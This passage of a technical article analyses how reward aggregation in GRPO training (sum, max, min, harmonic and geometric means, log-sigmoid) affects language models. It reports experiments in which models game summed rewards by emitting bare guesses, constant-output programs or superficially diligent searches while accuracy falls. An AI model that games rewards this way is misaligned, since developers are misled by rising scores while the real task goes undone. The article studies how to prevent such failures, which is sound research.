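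Sampling then compounds the lead, because GRPO can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. An action's average update is therefore proportional to its current probability. Under max, a response can only score 0 or 1. Let π be an action's probability, μ its chance of scoring 1, and s the policy's overall chance of scoring 1. The action's logit, the number that determines its probability, changes on average by π(μ − s), multiplied by a positive factor that is the same for every action. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, μ is 1 for guessing and 0.91 for reasoning.

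| Null, guess, reason | s | Update to guess | Update to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 5%, 45% | 0.46 | +0.027 | +0.203 |
| 0%, 10%, 90% | 0.92 | +0.008 | −0.008 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.955 | +0.023 | −0.023 |

At first, training reinforces reasoning far more than guessing, since reasoning is more common and both are better than doing nothing. Once the useless responses are gone, training favors guessing, which replaces reasoning faster as guesses become more common. Li and colleagues computed the same sequence for GRPO on the sum, from the starting point in the first row. The true reward rose at first and then fell towards 0.19, so a developer who stopped early would have seen only the improvement.

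The reversal can be very slow. In that computation, guessing took 10,235 updates to reach a probability of 99%. With η = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and a start at 1% guessing, it took about a million. The theorem describes only the eventual outcome of training, which a real run may stop too early to reach. If reasoning never failed (ρ = 1), the two actions would tie, and whichever was more common at the start would take over.

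Training on average updates is also unrealistic for rare behaviour. An action with a probability of one in a million gets a little reinforcement in every average update, but a run that samples eight responses per prompt may never produce it. Li and colleagues also simulated training with sampled groups, with ρ = 1 and η = 0, where guessing started at 42% and reasoning at 28%. All 300 runs ended in guessing, and the median run reached 90% after 2,433 steps, close to the predicted 2,416. This supports the approximation only for common actions.

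The model also leaves out most of the complexity of a real language model. Its rewards are all-or-nothing, and it makes one choice for one prompt. A real policy shares its parameters across prompts, so a habit of guessing learned on hard problems can spread to easy ones. Keeping η and ρ fixed is probably the biggest simplification, since a real model can get better at reasoning as it trains, or learn a kind of response between a long derivation and a bare guess.

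### What happened to real models

Li and colleagues trained language models on four pairs of rewards, each combining a primary reward for correctness with an auxiliary reward. The auxiliary rewards were for responses under 200 tokens, negative final answers, programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, and programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. Correct programs can meet the 60-millisecond limit. The researchers kept only programming problems whose reference solution took at least 10 milliseconds on a large input.

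The table gives pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts is correct, on problems the models had not trained on. Each run lasted 500 steps.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Before training | Correctness only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 200 tokens | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 60 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.096 |
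| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 3 ms | 0.176 | 0.325 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 200 tokens | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.220 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

Training on the sum did much worse than training on correctness alone in all eight cases. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B's responses shrank to an average of 9 tokens, compared with 310 after training on correctness alone. Its accuracy on a single attempt was 0.207, and three more attempts added almost nothing, presumably because it kept making the same guess. In programming, the smaller model wrote programs that printed a constant without reading the input.

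These policies did score well on the sum. The guessing Qwen3-4B that GRPO produced averaged 1.207 points per response, 1 for brevity and 0.207 for correctness. The model trained on correctness alone was right 50.3% of the time and brief 19.9% of the time, so it would have scored only 0.702. Even the best compromise that Li and colleagues trained, using a remedy that rewards brevity only in correct answers, would have scored 1.143.

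Counting the answers that were both short and correct wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because the count includes the guessing model's lucky guesses. That model gave short correct answers 20.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the model trained on correctness alone, so the sum looks like an improvement by that measure.

Accuracy can also hide a collapse when the model would have had low accuracy anyway. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on problems that were hard for it. Its accuracy was 0.172 with the summed reward, only slightly below the 0.201 it reached with correctness alone, but its median response under the sum was 8 tokens long.

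Larger models can also abandon the harder goal. Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained with the reward for negative answers, stayed within about 2% of the correctness-only run's accuracy for most of training. Its accuracy then collapsed, finishing at 0.044, against 0.708 for the correctness-only run. This resembles the slow takeover in the two-action model, although a single run can't establish the cause. With a brevity reward, the same model's median response fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training. The model then recovered, which the theorem does not predict. Its responses grew longer again but kept fluctuating in length, and it finished with an accuracy of 0.579.

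The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. Under the sum, this model learned to reason within the limit. Its accuracy was between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 when correctness was the only reward, and at least 93% of its responses were short. It therefore earned about 1.5 points per response, while bare guesses earned Llama models under 1.3, so guessing was not the sum's optimum. The two-action model has no equivalent of short reasoning, which is nearly always brief and still right more than half the time.

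Even then, a policy could miss the better outcome. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the same sum, rescaled. Rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but this copy collapsed into bare guesses. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B also collapsed under the sum. When a policy can achieve both goals, chance early in training may determine whether it does.

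Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model is a common safeguard, but it didn't help much here. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, both Qwen models still collapsed under the sum of correctness and brevity. With a coefficient of 1, they didn't collapse but barely learned anything. Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy, for example, rose only from 0.049 to 0.054.

### Collapse without a strict length limit

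Asking for too much brevity does not seem to fully explain these failures. A 200-token limit is harsh for competition mathematics, but Yuan and colleagues used a much more lenient length reward. It gave full marks to any response of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000, where the response would be cut off anyway. Accuracy and format (using the right tags) were also worth up to one point each.

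In the run where accuracy fell as the total reward rose, the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2 between steps 35 and 40. Over the same steps, responses became sharply shorter, more so than the length reward required.

The policy probably abandons accuracy because long reasoning puts all three rewards at risk. On a hard problem, a model may run out of tokens before it closes its tags, and lose the points for format and length as well as accuracy. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's three scores added up to about 2.2 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and to 0.6 on AIME, which is much harder. A short, well-formatted wrong answer scores 2 points on either. Training on the sum lowered the model's accuracy from 86.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500 and from 26.0% to 6.8% on AIME, a proportionally much larger drop on the harder problems.

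A correct response that also satisfies the other two rewards is still worth 3 points, so GRPO should reinforce it whenever it appears. Yuan and colleagues argue that such responses become too rare, which they call shortcut lock-in. They sampled eight responses per prompt. If every response had the same chance of being right, a group of eight would contain no correct answer 9% of the time at step 35, when accuracy was 0.258, and 47% of the time at step 40, when it was 0.090. Such a group provides no training signal about correctness, because GRPO can only compare the wrong answers on format and length.

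Their other experiments show that summing rewards is not always harmful. When they summed a reward model's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all three rose, probably because those scores tend to move together. On questions that required citations, Llama-3.1-8B improved on both correctness and citations in the ASQA dataset, but in ELI5 its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7 while its correctness score fell from 21.7 to 14.8. In one response, the model cited the relevant document but described a government department instead of naming Rob Davies, the correct answer given in the retrieved documents. The main results each come from a single training run, so small differences between them may be noise.

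### A search agent with five rewards

An independent example comes from Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training runs that went wrong on a small budget. One chapter describes an agent with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Training on correctness alone had stalled, so Verma added rewards for good searching habits. The total had five terms:

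- a score for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one
- a reward for basing the answer on the retrieved passages
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

At step 500, the agent's answers exactly matched the correct ones on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 this had fallen to about 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to around 0.50. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma suspected the limit was the cause and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

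Verma concludes that the agent learned to look like a good researcher because that was easier than finding the right answer. The book describes it as searching a lot, but its figures for step 1,000 show only about one search per question. One search followed by an answer that borrows words from the results would avoid both search penalties and earn the reward for using the passages, but it would often fail on questions that need facts from two documents.

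The theorem does not apply directly to this agent, because its rewards were graded and its episodes took several steps. In both cases, though, a policy could earn the auxiliary rewards whether or not its answer was right.

Adding up the terms probably caused the trade between habits and correctness, but it may not have caused the final breakdown. In another run in the book, an agent trained only on the answer-overlap score also collapsed, and it searched far too often. In a later comparison, an agent trained on a plain sum got worse but did not collapse completely. Verma also warns that the project's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points on each. The results are therefore better evidence that exact matches fell than of how far they fell.

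### When max is the right choice

Li and colleagues did not train any model on max, but some of their results also apply to max. When no response can earn both rewards, the sum and max each produce only two scores, one for a single success and one for none. GRPO's standardisation removes the size of the gap between them, so both aggregates give the same advantages. No correct program finished within 3 milliseconds, so the runs with that limit would have produced the same results under max.

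Max is worse than a sum when a model can meet both goals at once. Suppose a model could learn short reasoning that is always brief and right 60% of the time, while a bare guess is just as brief but right only 10% of the time (η = 0.1). The half-sum gives short reasoning 0.8 and guessing 0.55, so it rewards the model for switching to short reasoning. Max gives both 1 because both are always brief, which removes that incentive.

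Under a max, specialising in one reward is optimal, which is a problem only if the developer wants both goals met. Sometimes the rewards describe alternatives. If a prompt asks whether a conjecture is true, a proof or a counterexample is a complete answer, and no valid response could contain both. A max gives either one full reward, while a sum would score it as half a success. But a medical answer needs to be both accurate and clear, and a max would give full reward to one that is accurate but incomprehensible, or clear but wrong.

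The checkers for alternative goals still have to be equally reliable. If the counterexample checker is easy to fool and the proof checker is not, a policy trained on the max of their rewards will tend to learn to produce fake counterexamples.

Max can also be useful for judging one step in a longer task. *PORTool* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants that answer questions by calling tools such as weather and flight services. It tries several continuations from the same point in a conversation and scores each possible next step by the outcomes that follow, counting a correct final answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1. It then has to combine these outcomes into one score for the step.

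If step A led to one success in four continuations and step B to three in four, max gives both steps +1, while the average gives −0.5 to A and +0.5 to B. The average is more informative here. But a good step can have a low average just because the assistant handles the later steps badly, which further training could fix, and max still credits that step for making success possible.

When Wu and colleagues compared the rules in training, always averaging did worst. Always taking the max did better, but it could give too much credit to a step that had succeeded once by luck. Even a step that leads to success only a quarter of the time has about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. The best results came from a mixed rule that uses the max when it differs between the candidate steps and the average when the max is tied.

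Wu and colleagues used max to combine several outcomes of one step, all judged mainly by whether the final answer was correct. Max works there partly because the assistant will follow only one of the possible continuations and can learn to pick a good one. Correctness and brevity, however, are both required of the same response, so their result doesn't support using max to combine those two rewards.

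## Do min and harmonic mean prevent one-sided optimisation?

Min and the harmonic mean roughly amount to rewarding an answer only if it meets both goals, such as being correct and brief, so a short wrong guess earns nothing. Five of the eight policies that Li and colleagues trained on min still became one-sided, giving bare guesses or mostly negative answers. The reasons differ between the two auxiliary rewards.

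### Both or nothing

On 0/1 scores, min, the product, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean all act as AND, returning 1 if both scores are 1 and 0 otherwise. The harmonic mean needs a special case, because 2ab/(a + b) becomes 0/0 when both scores are 0, and the code must return 0 there. Any result for min on 0/1 rewards then also holds for the harmonic mean.

Adding 0.01 to both scores avoids the division by zero but breaks this equivalence. The harmonic mean is then 0.010 for a response that earns neither reward, 0.020 for one that earns a single reward, and 1.01 for one that earns both. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the small gap between 0.010 and 0.020 matters when no response in the group earns both rewards. In such a group, GRPO reinforces short wrong guesses over long wrong answers as strongly as it would under a sum. This version also meets the conditions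 of the theorem on symmetric aggregates, so in the two-action model guessing eventually takes over. Adding the constant doesn't cause this problem for min, which gives 0.01 whether a response earns one reward or neither.

Without such a constant, the theorem doesn't cover these aggregates. In the two-action model, guessing and reasoning both achieve joint success with probability η, so both have an average reward of η under min. As in the tie at ρ = 1, whichever action is more common at the start comes to dominate. A policy that starts with 45% reasoning and 5% guessing would end up reasoning under min, whereas it ended up guessing under a sum.

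That would make min safe for a model that starts out reasoning, but min turned Qwen3-1.7B into a guesser even though only 2.4% of its responses were under 200 tokens before training. The two-action model wrongly assumes that guessing and reasoning are equally likely to satisfy both rewards. A 300-token derivation can't satisfy both because it never earns the brevity point, while a bare guess always earns that point and is sometimes right.

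### A better policy that training missed

The table shows the brevity runs on the two smaller Qwen models. The gated reward gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, and gives half credit for a correct answer that is too long. The last column is the share of responses that were both correct and short, which is also the policy's average score under min.

| Model | Trained on | pass@4 | Mean tokens | Correct and short |
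|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Min | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Gated reward | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-4B | Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-4B | Min | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gated reward | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

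The min-trained Qwen3-4B scores 0.205 under min, while the same model trained on the gated reward would score 0.332. Min training therefore missed a policy that scores much higher under min. On the smaller model, the corresponding scores are 0.125 and 0.164, a difference of about twice the ±0.02 noise that Li and colleagues estimate for their test scores.

Qwen3-1.7B's responses before training suggest why. Only 0.6% were both correct and short. If these were spread evenly over the problems, about one in twenty groups of eight responses would contain any, and GRPO would learn nothing from the rest. Long answers received no reward even when they were correct, while about a quarter of the short ones received the full reward. Writing shorter answers therefore increased the reward immediately, and a bare guess is the easiest short answer to write.

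A policy might reach short reasoning more easily by first learning to solve problems at length and then shortening its solutions. Min does not reward the first step. On the larger model, the policy trained on correctness alone, which has taken that step, scores 0.118 under min, below the guesser's 0.205.

Once the policy guesses, it has little chance to learn anything else. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a single attempt was 0.205 and pass@4 was 0.219. For any problem with both right and wrong answers among its four attempts, these two measures differ by at least 0.25, so at most about 6% of problems can have had mixed results. On the rest, all four attempts were right or all four were wrong. Such a group has equal rewards and therefore zero advantages, so it gives the policy no reward signal to stop guessing. This explanation is an inference from the start and end of training, but it fits both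 models.

Min did much better on Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 50% and 55% of their problems before training because Li and colleagues chose an easier set for them. With a limit of 128 tokens, both models learned to reason briefly under min, and their accuracy was between 55% and 62%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone. The 3B model had collapsed into bare guesses under the sum, so min clearly helped it. Short correct reasoning was presumably common enough at the start for GRPO to find it.

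### An objective that ignores most problems

The reward for negative answers caused a different failure. A correct response can earn this reward on only about 5% of the problems. The last column shows how often each min-trained policy gave a negative answer.

| Model | pass@4 before training | Correctness only | Min | Negative answers under min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.140 | 0.481 | 0.387 | 4% |
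| Qwen3-4B | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.051 | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.811 | 0.939 | 0.083 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.873 | 0.926 | 0.235 | 82% |

On a problem whose answer is 12, the response "12" fails the sign check and "−12" is wrong. Every response gets 0 under min, so GRPO makes no update. The policy learns only from the 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. On those, it can raise its reward by solving the problem or by giving negative answers more often. If it then gives more negative answers on other problems too, min doesn't penalise it, because every response to those problems gets 0 anyway.

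The brevity runs missed a clearly better policy, but here min barely distinguishes a good policy from a terrible one. The Qwen3-4B policy trained on correctness alone solved half of all problems, but only 3.9% of its answers were negative, so its min score can't exceed 0.039. The policy trained on the sum gave only negative answers and was right 3.4% of the time, so its min score is 0.034.

This isn't multi-reward hacking under the strict definition, which excludes ties, because a policy that solved every problem would also maximise min. But these ties still cause the failure, because they leave the policy's behaviour on 95% of the prompts to be determined by whatever generalises from the other 5%.

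Qwen3-1.7B did better. It seems to have learned general problem-solving from the few useful problems, and its single-attempt accuracy rose from 0.068 to 0.215. Rewarding correctness alone raised accuracy to 0.310, so min still wasted much of the data.

If no response to any prompt can satisfy both rewards, as in the programming problems with the 3-millisecond limit, min should do no damage. Li and colleagues didn't train on min there, but if they had, every reward would have been 0 and the policy would not have changed. Training on the sum, by contrast, destroyed most of the policy's ability to write correct programs. A run that learns nothing is also easier to notice than one whose reward rises while the programs get worse.

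### What graded scores change

Min and the harmonic mean differ once scores can take values between 0 and 1. For example, four equally long responses might each score 0.2 for brevity but have different scores for solution quality.

| Quality | Brevity | Min | Advantage under min | Harmonic mean | Advantage under harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.29 | −0.2 |
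| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.31 | +0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 | +1.1 |

Under min, the policy learns nothing about quality from this group. The harmonic mean differs by less than 0.1 across the four responses, but GRPO's standardisation scales those differences up to advantages of normal size. If brevity also varied within the group, it would dominate and quality would mostly break ties, though quality would still have more influence than under min.

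Correctness checks often return only 0 or 1, so the developer may be able to give partial scores only for brevity. Even a crude change to the brevity score matters. For example, a long answer could score 0.5 instead of 0, while a short one still scores 1.

| Response | Min | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, long | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 |

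Li and colleagues used these exact rewards in two runs on Qwen3-1.7B, although they don't describe them as min or the harmonic mean. The runs tested how much the size of the brevity bonus matters in their gated reward. The min run reached an accuracy of 0.282, with 55% of responses short and 16.4% both correct and short. The harmonic mean run reached 0.270, with 43% short and 13.2% both. The difference in accuracy is within the noise. Min's larger bonus for being short may explain why it gave more short answers, although brevity didn't increase consistently with the bonus across the runs.

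The remaining runs in that test match min with long answers scored at 0.8, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.2. (The run that matches min at 0.67 also matches the harmonic mean at 0.5.) These runs all had accuracies between 0.25 and 0.27, and none collapsed. When long answers scored 0, min ended with an accuracy of 0.125. So min can work on this pair of rewards if a long correct answer still gets some reward.

Scoring long answers at 0.5 rather than 0 also gives correctness priority over brevity, even though min is a symmetric function. An answer that is too long loses half its reward, and a wrong answer loses all of it.

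### Molecules with several requirements

The best evidence for a balanced aggregate comes from drug design, where a molecule that fails one requirement may be useless however well it does on the others. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to edit molecules written as text. The model receives a molecule and a list of three to five properties, such as predicted ability to cross the blood–brain barrier. It has to improve the properties that fall short of a threshold and leave the others roughly unchanged.

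Each property has a margin, often 0.1. An edit succeeds if every deficient property improves by at least its margin and every other property stays within its margin of the old value. For training, Gao and colleagues convert each deficient property to a score between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(v − T))),

where v is the new value, T is the target, and α sets the steepness. A property exactly at its target scores 0.5. They make α inversely proportional to the margin, so that a miss by one margin costs the same for every property. A property that should stay unchanged gets a similar curve on each side of its allowed range. The reward is the geometric mean of all the scores.

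The effect is easiest to see with two deficient properties. Let each target lie one margin above the starting value, and let α be 5 divided by the margin. If the model has pushed the first property one margin beyond its target, that property scores 0.993, and the aggregate depends on the second property as follows.

| Second property | Its score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Min |
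|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Halfway to target | 0.076 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At target | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Under the arithmetic mean, ignoring the second property completely earns 0.50, the same as bringing both exactly to target. Getting the second property halfway to target adds only 0.03. The geometric mean more than triples over the same change, so it rewards the model for partial progress on the neglected property. With 0/1 scores, all three stricter aggregates would have been 0 in both of the first two rows.

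When scores can't exceed 1, even the geometric mean limits how high a one-sided molecule can score, although the limit rises as properties are added. With five properties, a molecule with four perfect scores and one property left unchanged still gets about 0.37 from the geometric mean, but only 0.03 from the harmonic mean. Both means rank it below a molecule that just meets all five targets, which gets 0.5 from each.

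These results are for the Mistral model on the five tasks closest to its earlier training. Every run started from a version of the model fine-tuned on examples. "Strict success" requires every property to pass its final threshold, and similarity measures how much of the original molecule the model kept.

| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
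| GRPO, arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of S-shaped scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |

Training on the arithmetic mean left the model worse than it started. Training on the geometric mean instead avoided this decline and raised the success rate by six percentage points. Similarity fell under the arithmetic mean. Since similarity isn't part of the reward, this suggests that the model was rewriting molecules heavily to improve a few easy properties.

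Gao and colleagues also tried a smooth version of min in GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each property's score separately within the group before combining them. In this variant, the arithmetic mean had a 9.5% success rate and the smooth min 37.3%. S-shaped scores raised the smooth min's rate to 47.0%. The full smooth-min version beat the full geometric-mean version on the Llama model, by 43.4% to 40.3%, but the geometric mean did better on Mistral, so neither is clearly better overall.

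However, the ablation doesn't include the arithmetic mean on S-shaped scores. One property has a margin of 1.0 while the rest have margins of 0.1 or 0.2, and in a plain average the property with the widest scale can dominate. The geometric mean avoids this problem, so some of its advantage may come from handling scales better rather than from penalising neglected properties. The same programs predict a molecule's properties during training and grade the final results, so the experiment couldn't detect a model that had learned to exploit their errors.

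It also matters that the starting model was already fairly good. It succeeded on a third of test molecules when allowed 20 candidates for each, whereas Qwen3-1.7B gave short correct answers 0.6% of the time. The Mistral model trained with the geometric mean gained at least 11 percentage points on the eight tasks where it had started above 10%, but less than 3 on the two where it had started below 5%. Those two tasks may simply be harder, but the pattern would also fit if a strict aggregate needs some joint successes to learn from.

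*GEOMA*, by Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues, tests a related approach on mathematics and tool use. It combines conflicting rewards, such as conciseness and correctness, with a soft minimum or with Nash welfare, which ranks responses by the product of their scores. In mathematics, it averaged 1.5% higher accuracy than GDPO, with 1.5 times the token efficiency. It also removes correlations between the rewards before combining them, so these figures don't isolate the effect of how the rewards are combined.

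### Turning the exponent

Wang and colleagues come closest to comparing rewards across the power-mean family. Their causal-coherence reward is the power mean of answer similarity and three influence measures. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO at several exponents and measured accuracy on four reasoning datasets, using another language model as the judge. The averages below are recomputed from the four datasets because some of the printed averages are half a point too high.

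| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 43.6% |
| Similarity only | 43.8% |
| Power mean, p = 10 | 42.4% |
| Power mean, p = 1 | 46.2% |
| Power mean, p = 0.2 | 50.2% |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 48.0% |

With an exponent of p = 10, the reward is close to a max, and the model did slightly worse than before training. The strictest setting, p = −2, beat the weighted sum (p = 1) by less than two points overall but lost to it on one dataset. The best result was at p = 0.2, close to the geometric mean. The harmonic mean, p = −1, lies between the two best exponents in the table, but Wang and colleagues didn't train on it, and two neighbouring runs are not enough to safely estimate its value at about 49%.

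The influence measures were usually the lowest scores, so lowering the exponent to p = −2 mostly rewarded influence rather than simply producing more balance. Wang and colleagues compare the p = −2 run to one trained on the influence measures alone, which averaged 46.4%.

Two other ablations by Wang and colleagues, both using the near-geometric exponent, suggest limits to this protection. Removing any one of the three influence measures reduced accuracy to between 28% and 32%, far below the untrained model. They attribute the drop to the policy using longer outputs as a shortcut. No aggregate, however strict, can protect a quality that no signal measures. Replacing the graded similarity score with a judge's 0/1 verdict gave an accuracy of 43.0%, no better than before training. They had warned that mixing binary and graded signals could make the updates oscillate. The result also fits the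 brevity runs, where an all-or-nothing score gave the policy too little to learn from.

### Evidence on the harmonic mean itself

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a language model on the max, min and harmonic mean of the same two rewards. Several claims about the harmonic mean here are therefore derived from its formula, including that it equals min on 0/1 scores, never exceeds twice the weaker score, and keeps some signal from the stronger score. Because min and the harmonic mean are identical on 0/1 rewards, the min runs with those rewards count as observations of both. The run that matched the harmonic mean with long answers scored at 0.5 also counts as an observation of it. For two fully graded rewards, how the harmonic mean compares with min in training is still a prediction.

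Researchers have used the harmonic mean as a training reward since at least 2019. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) trains a system to rewrite sentences in another style, such as turning a negative review into a positive one. Its reward is a weighted harmonic mean of a style score, which is the probability a classifier assigns to the target style, and a content score, which measures how well a second model can reconstruct the original sentence from the new one. The harmonic mean suits this task because the system could otherwise do well on one score alone, either by copying the input, which leaves the style wrong, or by producing a stock phrase of praise, which loses the content. The paper's use of the harmonic mean doesn't by itself show that it trains better than min or a product would.

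*Self-Harmony* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and has stronger results, but it uses the harmonic mean to choose which answer to reward rather than to combine rewards. It trains models on questions without known answers. The model answers each question several times, paraphrases it, and answers the paraphrase several times. The method then takes the harmonic mean of each answer's frequencies under the two wordings and treats the answer with the highest value as correct. Responses that match that answer get a reward of 1.

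Suppose one answer appears in 60% of responses to the original question but only 5% of responses to the paraphrase, and another appears in 30% of each. Adding the frequencies selects the first answer, by 0.65 to 0.60. The harmonic mean selects the second, by 0.30 to 0.09. The rationale for favouring the second is that a correct answer should still appear when the question is reworded, while many mistakes depend on the particular wording.

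This method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60.5% to 91.6%. It ranked first in 28 of 30 comparisons with other ways of training without answers, and none of its runs collapsed. The gains can't be credited to the harmonic mean alone, since the method also changes how the model generates its responses. The setting also suits the harmonic mean unusually well, because both frequencies are on the same scale with the same zero. A low frequency under one wording is also a reason to doubt the answer, which isn't true of a low brevity score.

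## What do bounded and saturating rewards add?

Min and the harmonic mean replace the sum, but a developer can also keep the sum and reshape each reward before adding it, so that an extremely high score adds little more than a good one. Researchers have mostly tried this with scores from reward models, which have no natural maximum and which a policy can keep raising by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

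### A maximum, saturation and a ceiling

A reward signal is bounded above if no response can score higher than some fixed number. It saturates if each further improvement adds less than the one before. The logarithm of a positive score saturates but isn't bounded above, because it grows without limit as the score does. A score capped at 5 is bounded above, but the step from 4 to 5 still earns as much as the step from 0 to 1. Both properties describe a single signal, whereas the harmonic mean and min cap the combined reward at a level that depends on the weaker signal.

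Capping each reward doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, correctness and brevity each had a maximum of 1, and training on their sum still produced nine-token guesses. These caps keep the total from exceeding the weaker score plus 1, but a short wrong answer already reaches that limit by scoring 0 for correctness and 1 for brevity.

A signal can have a maximum, saturate, and still allow hacking when added to another. The sigmoid,

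σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

is the S-shaped curve that Gao and colleagues used to score molecules, and it flattens as z grows above 0. Two scores of −1 become 0.27 each, or 0.54 in total. A policy that abandons one goal and drives the other score very high gets nearly 1. Whenever both scores are below 0, a sum of sigmoids therefore pays for specialising, and a policy that is still bad at both goals is in exactly that position.

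A combined reward discourages specialising only if failure on one signal lowers it by more than the other signal can ever raise it. Applying the logarithm of the sigmoid to each signal gives the reward this property, because the function stays below 0 and has no lower bound.

| Signals added together | Maximum | Saturates | Highest total when one raw score is very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | No | No | Unlimited |
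| Logarithms | No | Yes | Unlimited |
| Scores clipped to between −c and c | Yes | Only by stopping abruptly at c | 0, the same as two scores of 0 |
| Sigmoids | Yes | Yes | 1, the same as two scores of 0 |
| Log-sigmoids | Yes | Yes | Very low |

### Clipping

The simplest bound is clipping, which counts any score above c as c and any score below −c as −c. Researchers were already clipping rewards in 2015 to train networks to play Atari games. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested clipping while training Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with a reward model that tended to favour longer answers. The training used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which is older than GRPO and trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn.

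Chen and colleagues trained with a clipping limit of c = 2, with c = 4 and without clipping, while also varying the learning rate and several other settings. A well-chosen c improved the quality of answers of a given length, as judged by GPT-4. With another algorithm, they found that a tight limit such as c = 1 could hinder learning. If one response scores 1.5 and another 3, both are clipped to 1, so the policy has no reason to prefer the better one. They concluded that clipping needs careful tuning, and had more success training the reward model to separate length from quality.

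### The log-sigmoid transformation

A smooth curve avoids the abrupt cut-off, but the developer has to decide where it should bend. This is difficult with reward models because developers usually train them on comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the score, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt would change no prediction, but it would move them all to a different part of the curve.

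Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, solve this by first subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to the reference. A response with centred score z is good with probability σ(z), and its transformed reward is log σ(z).

The logarithm comes from the penalty that developers usually impose on a policy for drifting from the starting model. With a reward u and a penalty of weight λ, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

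π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting model. Setting u(y) to the logarithm of P(good) turns this into π₀(y) · P(good)^(1/λ). When λ is 1, Bayes' rule says that this is the distribution of the starting model's responses given that they are good. A smaller λ favours good responses more strongly.

With two rewards, the aim is a response that is good on both counts. Suppose that, for a fixed prompt and response, the two judgements are independent. Then

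P(good on both) = σ(z₁) · σ(z₂),

and taking logarithms gives

log P(good on both) = log σ(z₁) + log σ(z₂).

The sum of the transformed rewards is therefore the log-probability that the response is good on every criterion. The two responses below show how this differs from summing the raw rewards.

| Centred scores | Raw sum | Probability of being good on each | Probability of being good on both | Sum of log-sigmoids |
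|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, −2) | 3 | 0.993 and 0.119 | 0.118 | −2.13 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.731 and 0.731 | 0.534 | −0.63 |

The lopsided response has the higher raw sum, but the even one has a much higher log-sigmoid sum. Raising the score of 5 further hardly helps, because the joint probability cannot exceed σ(−2) ≈ 0.119. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so a small gain on the score of −2 raises the log-sigmoid sum about 130 times as much as the same gain on the score of 5.

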